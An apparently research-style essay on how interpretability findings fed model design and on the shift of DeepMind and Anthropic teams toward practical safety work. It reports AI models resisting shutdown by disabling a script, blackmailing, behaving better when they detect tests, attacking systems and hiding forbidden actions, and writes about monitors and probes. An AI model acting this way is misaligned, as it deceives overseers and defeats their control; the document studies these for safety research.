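Designs from this line are now in large production models. The Nemotron 3 family from the chip maker NVIDIA consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers. Mamba-2 is Gu and Dao's successor to Mamba, and mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their weights for each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the models keep only a few attention layers because an attention layer stores more information as the model generates text, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a constant amount. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest model in the family, with 550 billion weights, has five times the output speed of other leading open models at the same accuracy, though compressed expert layers and predicting several tokens at once also contributed to that speed. NVIDIA kept the same hybrid design in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

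The descent is clear on paper: Mamba-2 came from Mamba, Mamba took its block from H3, and H3's designers used tasks modelled on induction heads. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, the connection is looser. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. Most of its efficiency with long texts comes from Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that stores information in a matrix W:

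W ← W D + β ( v − W D k ) kᵀ

Here k is the key of the new token, v is its value, and β sets how strongly the layer updates its memory. The layer looks up what W already returns for k and stores only the difference between that and v. The matrix D makes old information fade at a different rate for each feature. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that if all the rates are equal, this becomes an earlier design called Gated DeltaNet.

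Gated DeltaNet was introduced as an improvement on Mamba-2, so H3 is among its ancestors. But researchers had already applied the delta rule, which stores only the difference, to linear attention in 2021, before anyone published on induction heads. Kimi estimates that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and credits the architecture together with better data and training. The company said at launch that K3 still trailed the best proprietary models. The makers of those models mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the models use similar layers.

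The general approach has spread. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the H3 hybrid, Jamba and Kimi Linear as examples of one common strategy, which alternates several layers that need less compute with an occasional full-attention layer. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), other recent models combine linear attention with attention over a short window, as Based did. These similarities don't prove that the later models derive from the earlier ones, since several groups could have independently thought of mixing layers with different compute needs.

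The change of architecture, which earlier explanations helped bring about, also means that researchers who want to explain or monitor hybrid models have to redo some of the work they did on transformers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when hybrid models retrieve information, the full-attention layers perform the lookup, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what to look up. This resembles the two steps of an induction head, but different components carry them out.

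### Was this a real spillover?

H3 worried some alignment researchers as soon as it appeared, and helped start a debate about whether interpretability teams should publish their results. Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction heads paper, said on the podcast AXRP that he thought the paper might have inspired a new rival to the transformer. His best guess at how his work could do net harm was by speeding up AI in general. He worried more about research that finds and fixes flaws in the largest models than about explanations of small ones.

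Other alignment researchers then disagreed about what H3 showed. One view was that it gave a concrete example of spillover, which had been a mostly theoretical fear until then, because its designers credited Anthropic's paper and their model could handle longer texts more efficiently. A sceptic argued that H3 should change few minds, because people had credited interpretability with advances before, and none of those advances had reached the best models or survived scaling up. Even the sceptic didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything, since a single exception could matter a great deal.

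Later evidence favours the view that the spillover was real. A descendant of H3 makes up much of a model with 550 billion weights, so the claim that nothing of this kind survives scaling no longer holds. The sceptical reading was reasonable in 2023, as H3 itself never became a standard component and Zoology soon exposed its weakness. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's share in the spillover was modest. Associative recall was already an established test in machine learning, and Gu and Dao point out that selection generalises the gates of much older recurrent networks. The near tie between the two hybrids in Fu's own table implies that a team without the H3 layer could have built nearly as good a model.

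The induction task made the problem hard to ignore because the older designs scored only 7 and 36 per cent on it. They scored 78 and 86 per cent on associative recall, which looks like a weakness that more training might fix. Without the induction task, researchers would probably still have noticed the problem, but later.

### Where attention goes when there is nothing to find

An attention head often has nothing useful to attend to. An induction head, for example, has no earlier occurrence to find when the current word is new to the text. But the head's attention weights must still sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere. Trained models usually put most of it on the first token, which every later token can attend to, and give that token a value that adds almost nothing to the output. A token used this way is called an attention sink.

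Some invented numbers show why this matters for long texts. Suppose a head sees 100 tokens, and the exponent in the weight formula is 6 for the first token and 0 for each of the others. The first token's share is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 99) ≈ 0.80

and the other 99 tokens share the remaining 0.20. To save memory, a developer might keep only the most recent tokens in the KV cache and discard the oldest. Once the first token is gone, the other 99 share a total weight of 1.00. If the sink's value was close to zero, the head's output is suddenly about five times as large, although nothing relevant has changed in the text. The same happens in many heads at once, and the model's predictions fall apart.

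This explained a failure that was puzzling because the discarded token usually carries no important information. It also suggested a simple fix, keeping the first few tokens permanently along with the recent ones. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed that this keeps a model's predictions stable on very long streams of text. The model still can't use anything it has discarded from the middle, so the fix doesn't give it a longer memory.

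The same paper tested the explanation by deliberately giving a model a sink. Its researchers trained two models of 160 million weights under identical conditions, except that one had an extra token at the start of every training text. The ordinary model needed several early tokens to stay stable, while the other needed only the added token and consistently put its spare attention there. Training loss fell similarly for both models. The extra token therefore made long streams easier to handle without noticeably improving prediction.

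Later designs removed the need for a token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released with open weights in August 2025, each head learns a number s that appears only in the denominator of the weights:

a(i, j) = exp( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d ) / ( exp(s) + Σₘ exp( qᵢ · kₘ / √d ) )

In the example, setting s to 6 and dropping the first token would leave the other 99 tokens with a total weight of 0.20, as before. This lets a head attend to almost nothing. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team achieved the same effect by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off. Models with the gate trained more stably and performed better, and the sinks largely disappeared.

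The gpt-oss term follows almost directly from the explanation, but it is one of many design choices in those models, so their overall scores are weak evidence of what it contributes. The Qwen result is stronger evidence that a gate helps, but weaker evidence that understanding sinks led to the gate. The team compared many kinds and positions of gate, and attributed much of the improvement to effects other than the missing sinks. A systematic search could have found much of that improvement without any theory of where attention goes.

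### A list of improvements, and the bitter lesson

Christopher Potts, of Stanford University, thinks that critics underrate what analysis has already contributed. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a list of improvements that he says could be much longer:

- In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network responds to, and used it to find a leading image classifier.
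- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and Based.
- Causal abstraction, a method for matching a network's internal parts to the steps of an algorithm, improved ways of steering language models from the inside.
- Work on register tokens, which are extra blank tokens in the input, improved transformers for images.
- Long study of attention sinks and unusually large internal values brought many basic improvements.

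Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, even when it relies on intuition and trial runs. This fairly describes how people improve models, but it makes the claim easier to defend, because almost every advance involves somebody studying why the previous version failed. The list is better evidence that explanations are useful than that interpretability teams' specialised methods are useful.

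The list also leans heavily towards capabilities. Steering can serve safety, but classifiers, state space models and image transformers mainly perform tasks better or more efficiently. Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that he had no comparable safety successes to cite, and he thought that safety gains had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and careful software design. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, for instance, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped fix it. His assessment is somewhat too harsh, since researchers had already used the refusal direction to train more robust models in 2024, but no safety application had spread as widely as the remedies for attention sinks.

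The sceptics of H3 had a general reason to expect little from such work. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his "bitter lesson" that simple methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. If interpretability mostly inspires hand-designed structure, larger models will sooner or later overtake the designs that come from it.

Potts replies that an explanation doesn't have to produce a specialised design. Early transformers, for example, gave each position in a text its own fixed code. Researchers studied where this failed and replaced it with schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old codes would not have done this. The sceptics themselves allowed a few exceptions, including attention, better position codes and the shortcut connections that let information skip layers.

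H3's history partly supports both sides. As Sutton would predict, designers soon replaced its most hand-built part, a shift step for remembering the last few tokens. Within a year they were using selection, which lets training decide what to remember. But they still judge new layers by recall, the weakness the shift step was meant to address. Savings in computation are also a special case, because a layer that needs less computation lets a developer train a larger model on longer texts. An explanation that leads to such savings helps developers use scale, as μP did, instead of competing with it.

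### What the two explanations were worth

In both cases, an explanation came before at least one new design and influenced it. The H3 team started from the induction task, found two missing abilities and built a layer to supply them. The streaming remedy follows directly from the account of sinks and would be odd to try without that account. Trial and error could have led to more of the later work without the explanations, particularly the Qwen gates and the choice to mix a few attention layers with layers that need less compute.

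Researchers had tested both explanations well. Olsson's team removed induction heads and changed when they formed, although the causal evidence was clear only in small models. Zoology separately supported the diagnosis of state space models by tracing most of their deficit to recall. For sinks, when researchers trained models with a dedicated token, attention moved to that token, although it could have spread over the early tokens as usual.

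The record on unfamiliar inputs is less consistent. H3 scored perfectly on short strings, but this didn't carry over to recall in real text. Mamba solved the induction task at thousands of times its training length but still did badly at extracting facts from documents. The explanation of attention sinks did better because it was about an unfamiliar situation from the start, a text that grows too long for the model's memory.

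Research on induction heads helped capabilities before it helped safety, and so far it has helped capabilities more. Nine months after Anthropic's paper, H3's designers had a competitive model, and the line now includes models that generate text several times as fast as their rivals. Inoculation prompting, training on reasons, recovery examples and DPO did not draw on induction heads. Some alignment researchers conclude from this pattern that general knowledge about networks will mostly end up serving capabilities, because that work is easier and employs more people, and that interpretability should therefore concentrate on what models value. Others answer that a new approach adds little to capabilities work, which already has many, but may add a lot to safety work, which has few. The H3 line partly supports this answer, because its designers could have arrived at much the same models through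 gates, the delta rule and older recall tests.

Safety research played little part in explaining attention sinks, so they aren't evidence that it speeds up AI. Engineers who needed to run models on long texts had their own reasons to find out where attention was going, and they did so within about a year of looking closely at the failure. So even if safety teams withheld explanations of components that limit speed or cost, others would probably find them before long.

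## Why two interpretability teams turned from full understanding to practical problems

Induction heads and attention sinks are small parts of a network, but the mechanistic interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to explain whole models in the same way, by reverse-engineering them part by part. Both teams now prioritize safety problems that current models already have. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's announced a similar one on 3 December 2026. Few people had worked more on full understanding, so their reasons for turning away from it are evidence about how much safety methods need it.

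### What each team changed

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by the progress they and others had made in reverse-engineering models, and that some obstacles looked hard to overcome. When researchers switch off a component to see what it does, other components may take over its function, which makes the result harder to interpret. Models also increasingly act as agents that write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single decision can depend on many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising that they were being tested and behaving better as a result.

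The team now starts from a problem that will matter for more powerful systems. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for the real one, and tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders and now expects a stronger justification for work on toy models. Researchers still do open-ended exploration, but with a deadline, usually about two weeks. After that, they look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. They don't claim that fully reverse-engineering a model is impossible, and they disagree about how much undirected basic science to do.

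Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, by splitting the model into understandable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read internal activity directly could catch misbehaviour that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions,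 and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

The team kept some basic science, on how models think and how they generalise from training. An example is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, here recording how small changes in the model's internal state affect what comes later. The original lens averages these tables over N positions in many texts, with equal weight:

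J = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢ

Some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore group similar internal states into clusters, compute one table J(c) for each cluster c, and learn how much weight w(c) to give it:

J = Σ w(c) J(c)

In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The improved lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which is basic science but also necessary for monitoring.

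The two decisions shouldn't count as independent judgments. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, which describes work by his group as a model to follow and takes its main example from that work.

### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder approximates a model's internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

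h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and fᵢ is how active that concept is. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any one token. Researchers usually graded autoencoders by their error for a given number of active features. The team lowered this error, but nobody could say what that meant for understanding the model, or how low the error would have to be.

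In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried a practical task instead. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the internal state:

p = σ( w · h + c )

where p is the estimated probability of harmful intent and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The sparse version used only k of the autoencoder's features:

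p = σ( Σ wᵢ fᵢ + c ), with i running over the k chosen features

The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts, since it could use everything in the internal state. But they thought a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so would generalize better out-of-distribution.

They trained on 4,046 examples, leaving out jailbreaks, and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmless examples contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

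The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe using about twenty features fitted that data and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

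They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of h instead of h. This probe scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So the approximation was missing information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown this.

The experiment doesn't show why the features failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a model that recognises it well. Or it may be such a combination, but the autoencoder missed the relevant directions. Accidental patterns could also have their own features, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't stop it from learning those patterns. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. Their result is strong evidence about how useful autoencoders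 are for this task, but much weaker evidence about how networks store concepts.

The comparison also slightly understated the autoencoders' value, because they had helped to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut. However, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found such flaws with simpler methods too. They compared probes under several difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels, and the autoencoders rarely gave an advantage.

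In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, so they could check the results against the right answer. The autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of the features. Features in real networks may be easier or harder to recover, but this result makes it risky to treat an autoencoder's dictionary as a list of what a model contains.

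Autoencoders are still good at finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers used them to find OpenAI's toxic persona feature and to discover that models represent whether they know anything about a given person or thing. Once researchers know what they are looking for, Google DeepMind recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method. The baseline in the harmful-intent experiment had an unplanned benefit, because it is a detector that needs little compute and could monitor models already in use.

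### How much understanding the Sonnet 4.5 test took

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said a few case studies had influenced his thinking. His team's post works through one of them, Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

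Lindsey's group looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being tested. The method they ended up with needs one pair of prompts. To illustrate, one prompt might describe an obvious test and the other an ordinary working day. The difference between the internal states they produce is a steering vector:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary)

When the researchers subtracted a multiple of this vector during the alignment tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. (Lynch and colleagues give about 7 per cent for the blackmail test alone.)

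This took some understanding. The researchers had to suspect that the perfect score reflected the model recognising the test. They also had to know, from years of earlier interpretability research, that networks often represent a concept as a direction they could add or subtract. But they didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, which components carry the signal, or how it changes the model's decision. Sparse autoencoders didn't beat the single pair of prompts, although Google DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of steering easier.

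Interpreting the 8 per cent takes more understanding than producing it did. The vector contains every difference between the two prompts, so it is really

v = t + e

where t is the signal for being tested and e is everything else. Subtracting v removes both. If e happened to include something like caution, the researchers would have made the model less cautious, and the misbehaviour would come from their intervention. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and think it unlikely in this case.

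Several other vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests, yet didn't lead to blackmail. Perhaps they only stopped the model from talking about the test while it still recognised one, or perhaps the vectors that did lead to blackmail contained something extra. We can't tell which explanation is right from a score, but we could from a mechanistic account of how recognising a test affects the model's decision. Until then, 8 per cent is a rough estimate of how often the model would resort to blackmail if it believed the situation was real, though it is enough to show that nobody should rely on the score of zero.

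The project also began without a target. Lindsey's group steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed more. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they would probably have found one, but they would have learned nothing from it about the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Problems solved from the outside

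Sometimes researchers don't need to look at a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. In the test, the model solves maths problems one at a time and is told that it will be shut down before it finishes. It can disable the shutdown script, and occasionally it did, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

The team read Gemini's written reasoning, and the model seemed confused. It had two conflicting instructions and sometimes prioritised the maths. When the researchers tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown takes absolute precedence, the model always complied. Analysing its internal activity would have added little. But the explanation had limits, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified prompt.

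The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a similar case, in a product that millions of people were using. According to Potts, informal analysis found the causes, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, apparently without studying the model's internals. OpenAI may have done more than it published, and Potts himself calls sycophancy only adjacent to safety. Still, ordinary methods were enough to fix a serious fault in a leading model.

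If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, Potts says, he would spend heavily on behavioural tests designed to break it, with large teams of people and AI systems looking for weaknesses. He would also fund interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. Within two months of his writing, at least one set of behavioural tests had arguably failed for Sonnet 4.5.

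These cases weaken the claim that safety depends on mechanistic understanding, but they give less support to the claim that safety can be achieved without explanations. The Gemini team had a hypothesis about the cause and checked a prediction derived from it. OpenAI's engineers also looked for causes before changing the training. The two teams have largely stopped requiring that an explanation describe the computation inside the network.

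### What a score leaves out

AI agents can search for alignment methods without even a behavioural explanation. The automated researchers that proposed 1,601 methods reduced known faults this way, although their methods tended to accumulate unnecessary parts. A method that scored well may not work elsewhere, which matters because so many were tried.

If agents try 1,600 equally good methods against one fault, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best method will appear to beat the average by about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 7 points. That advantage disappears on a fresh test. Repeating the original test reduces random error but doesn't remove quirks of the test that favour the same methods every time. The methods that agents find therefore need checking on new prompts and other models before anyone treats them as general. An explanation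 of why a method works can help to choose those checks, because it predicts where the method should stop working.

Google DeepMind's team recognises this danger in its own approach. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss models that lie more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy task might differ from the real problem, and to replace the task when it does.

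*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the Google DeepMind post, argues that such precautions don't address the main problem. Research on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and under the new rules it has to compete with methods that ignore the internals and need fewer resources. Projects will survive if they beat those methods on the chosen task, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. In theory a team can value both understanding and results, but results are easier to measure and will tend to crowd out understanding. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

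Nanda and colleagues' partial answer is that a task can measure understanding. In one exercise they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The investigators also had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful approaches amounted to a clever search through text. As the critics would expect, investigators could succeed by easier means than understanding the model, even on a task that was designed to reward understanding and seems to be just what interpretability is for.

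A broader objection is that nobody could have set a proxy task for the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be used for, and a two-week deadline would have hindered them. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it most. Other alignment researchers add that curiosity about how minds work also drove much of the progress in AI capabilities, so research driven by it is not obviously safe.

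One project that Google DeepMind's team supervised shows how simple measurements can lead to understanding. To learn what training for reasoning adds to a model, the researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, using KL divergence, the same measure with which Qi and colleagues found shallow refusals. The two models' predictions were mostly similar, and the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", in which the model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well.

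This suggested that the base model could already correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. To test that, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when the base model should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers started out of curiosity and found a task later, so the choice between understanding and metrics is less strict than the critics suggest. The project also produced knowledge that a developer of stronger reasoning models could use at least as easily as a safety researcher could, so a practical approach doesn't prevent spillover.

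Lindsey's group relies on metrics less than Google DeepMind's does. It explores freely, sometimes for a month or two, and uses an objective task mainly to confirm a finding at the end. This has worked well, but the group is often the first to look inside a new Claude model and can read its training records, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it starts. Researchers without that access have more reason to set deadlines.

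### Cammarata's case that networks are readable

The decision to give up on full understanding rests partly on the belief that networks are too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the original evidence, some of which he had helped produce at OpenAI.

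That evidence concerned neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network without enough neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. They built sparse autoencoders mainly to do this.

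Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1 had ordinary design problems that overloaded its later layers, and that weak tools made the result look worse. Researchers had originally found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. After he added techniques others had developed to help deep networks learn, without changing the network's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several.

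If this is right, spillover also runs from capabilities to interpretability, because engineers changed the design to make networks perform better and the change also made the networks easier to understand.

He proposes that neurons in language models start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

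He acknowledges that the numbers depend on judgements about what counts as one job and how much attention to give to a neuron's weaker activity. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These are related, but a stricter judge might count them as separate jobs. Nanda's team suspects that a model's performance also depends on a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which one would expect to find in weak activity. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

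Several researchers were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings.

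Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label for a neuron describes what makes it active, while an explanation of blackmail would have to describe how a very large number of neurons combine, over many steps, to produce a threat. Cammarata's claim matters for the two teams' decisions if such explanations take less work when researchers study the network directly, with AI agents running the experiments. Researchers could test this fairly by repeating Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent test with a handful of the network's own neurons in place of the autoencoder's features.

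### OpenAI and Goodfire

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic has backed. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible partnership as well as a purchase.

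The two companies do now work together in one respect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a conflict of interest when it assesses OpenAI's models, and the programme's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

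OpenAI's reported motive, to find out why models had done harm, resembles Lindsey's. The talks are therefore some evidence that developers value internal explanations when a real incident is hard to diagnose from the outside. They are poor evidence that the explanations would mainly serve safety. Someone who could read a network as easily as Cammarata hopes could find out why it attacked a computer system, but also where it wastes computation or gets a calculation wrong, and a buyer that builds frontier models would find both worth paying for.

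## How laboratories decide what to publish, and whether spillover can be measured

Nine months after Anthropic published its work on induction heads, other researchers had used it to design H3. Anthropic could also have shared the work only with people it trusted, delayed it, or kept it private. Each option has drawbacks. Because DPO was public, several groups were able to notice that it can make preferred answers less likely. A team that keeps a finding private loses this kind of checking, and other safety teams may spend months rediscovering it. A delay postpones the capabilities work, but also any safety work that would have used the finding. Sharing within a trusted group keeps some of the checking, if such a group exists and its members don't leak the finding.

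### Judging each finding separately

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) say there is no general answer. They think the decision depends mainly on how much a finding helps alignment relative to capabilities. They recommend publishing widely unless the finding could help capabilities a lot, in which case the team should first show it to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

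This advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as they acknowledge, a finding's value for alignment and its value for capabilities probably rise together. Both come from understanding the network better. Interpretability had contributed to very few capability gains by 2023, but perhaps only because it wasn't yet good enough to contribute much to anything. They also expect a few publication decisions to account for most of the effect, so a team that has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about what would happen if it published a major one.

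Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their views, which differed widely. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability tools make a network perform worse, so publishing those carries little risk. He added that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Neel Nanda also thought that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. He was willing to ask whether a result would directly help someone building stronger models, but thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse the field. He told newcomers in particular to worry less, because a first project done without a mentor is unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

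Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted much more secrecy. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community that shares its research freely among its members, keeps it from everyone else, and promises not to use it to build stronger systems. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field came close to understanding AI well enough to make a real difference, it would find serious capability improvements first, so it would have to start working in private before then. He thought keeping direct capabilities research private was much more important than keeping interpretability research private.

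The main reply is that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so an openly published result may speed up interpretability by a larger proportion. But the capabilities field also has more people looking for ideas and more money for testing them, so the result could speed up capabilities more. Which effect is larger depends on the finding, so Hobbhahn and Chan's question remains.

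Another reply is that secrecy harms tools more than ideas. A single insight can stay within a small group and keep most of its value, but software for looking inside models improves when thousands of people use it, report problems and fix small things. One defender of openness would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily. Potts goes further and wants interpretability researchers to seek methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, which is the kind of work Soares would want to keep private first.

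### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers will know how to align very capable systems in 10 years, but dangerous capabilities will arrive in 8. For 2 years, the world would have systems it can't align. A team then makes one of two findings. The first shortens both times by a fifth. The second shortens the time to alignment by a fifth, but the time to dangerous capabilities by only a twentieth.

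Suppose also that sharing a finding only with a trusted group gives half the alignment benefit of publishing it, because fewer people use it, and a tenth of the capabilities benefit, because a little leaks out.

| | Years to alignment | Years to dangerous capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| First finding, published | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| First finding, trusted group | 9 | 7.84 | 1.16 |
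| Second finding, published | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Second finding, trusted group | 9 | 7.96 | 1.04 |

If the gap is what matters, the team should share the first finding privately and publish the second. This is a numerical example of Hobbhahn and Chan's advice, and it shows that secrecy can be the worse choice even for a finding that brings danger closer.

In general, let A and C be the years to alignment and to dangerous capability, and let a finding shorten them by the fractions a and c. The gap becomes

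A(1 − a) − C(1 − c)

and it narrows whenever aA > cC. With these dates, that means c < 1.25a. A finding can therefore help capabilities somewhat more than alignment, in proportion, and still narrow the gap. This only happens because alignment started out further away and the same percentage saves more years. However, a finding that speeds up both equally can never close the gap, since 10 and 8 stay in the ratio of five to four however much they shrink.

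The date when dangerous capabilities arrive also matters, apart from the gap, because some protections take a fixed number of years however good the research is. A treaty that took governments 7 years to negotiate and enforce would arrive a year before dangerous capabilities if there were no findings, but more than six months after them if the team published the first finding. Someone who relies on laws and treaties should therefore care more about this date than about the gap, and should prefer more secrecy than someone who relies on technical alignment.

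### What organisations say they do

MIRI adopted the strictest known publication policy in 2018. It kept most new results private by default and released one only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI doesn't build frontier models, so withholding a finding largely kept it from the people who could have used it to build a stronger model.

Chris Olah, who has led much of Anthropic's interpretability research, described a different approach in 2023. Anthropic doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe. That is consistent with the purpose of the review, but outsiders therefore can't tell how large a benefit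 Anthropic requires, or how often a review changes the outcome.

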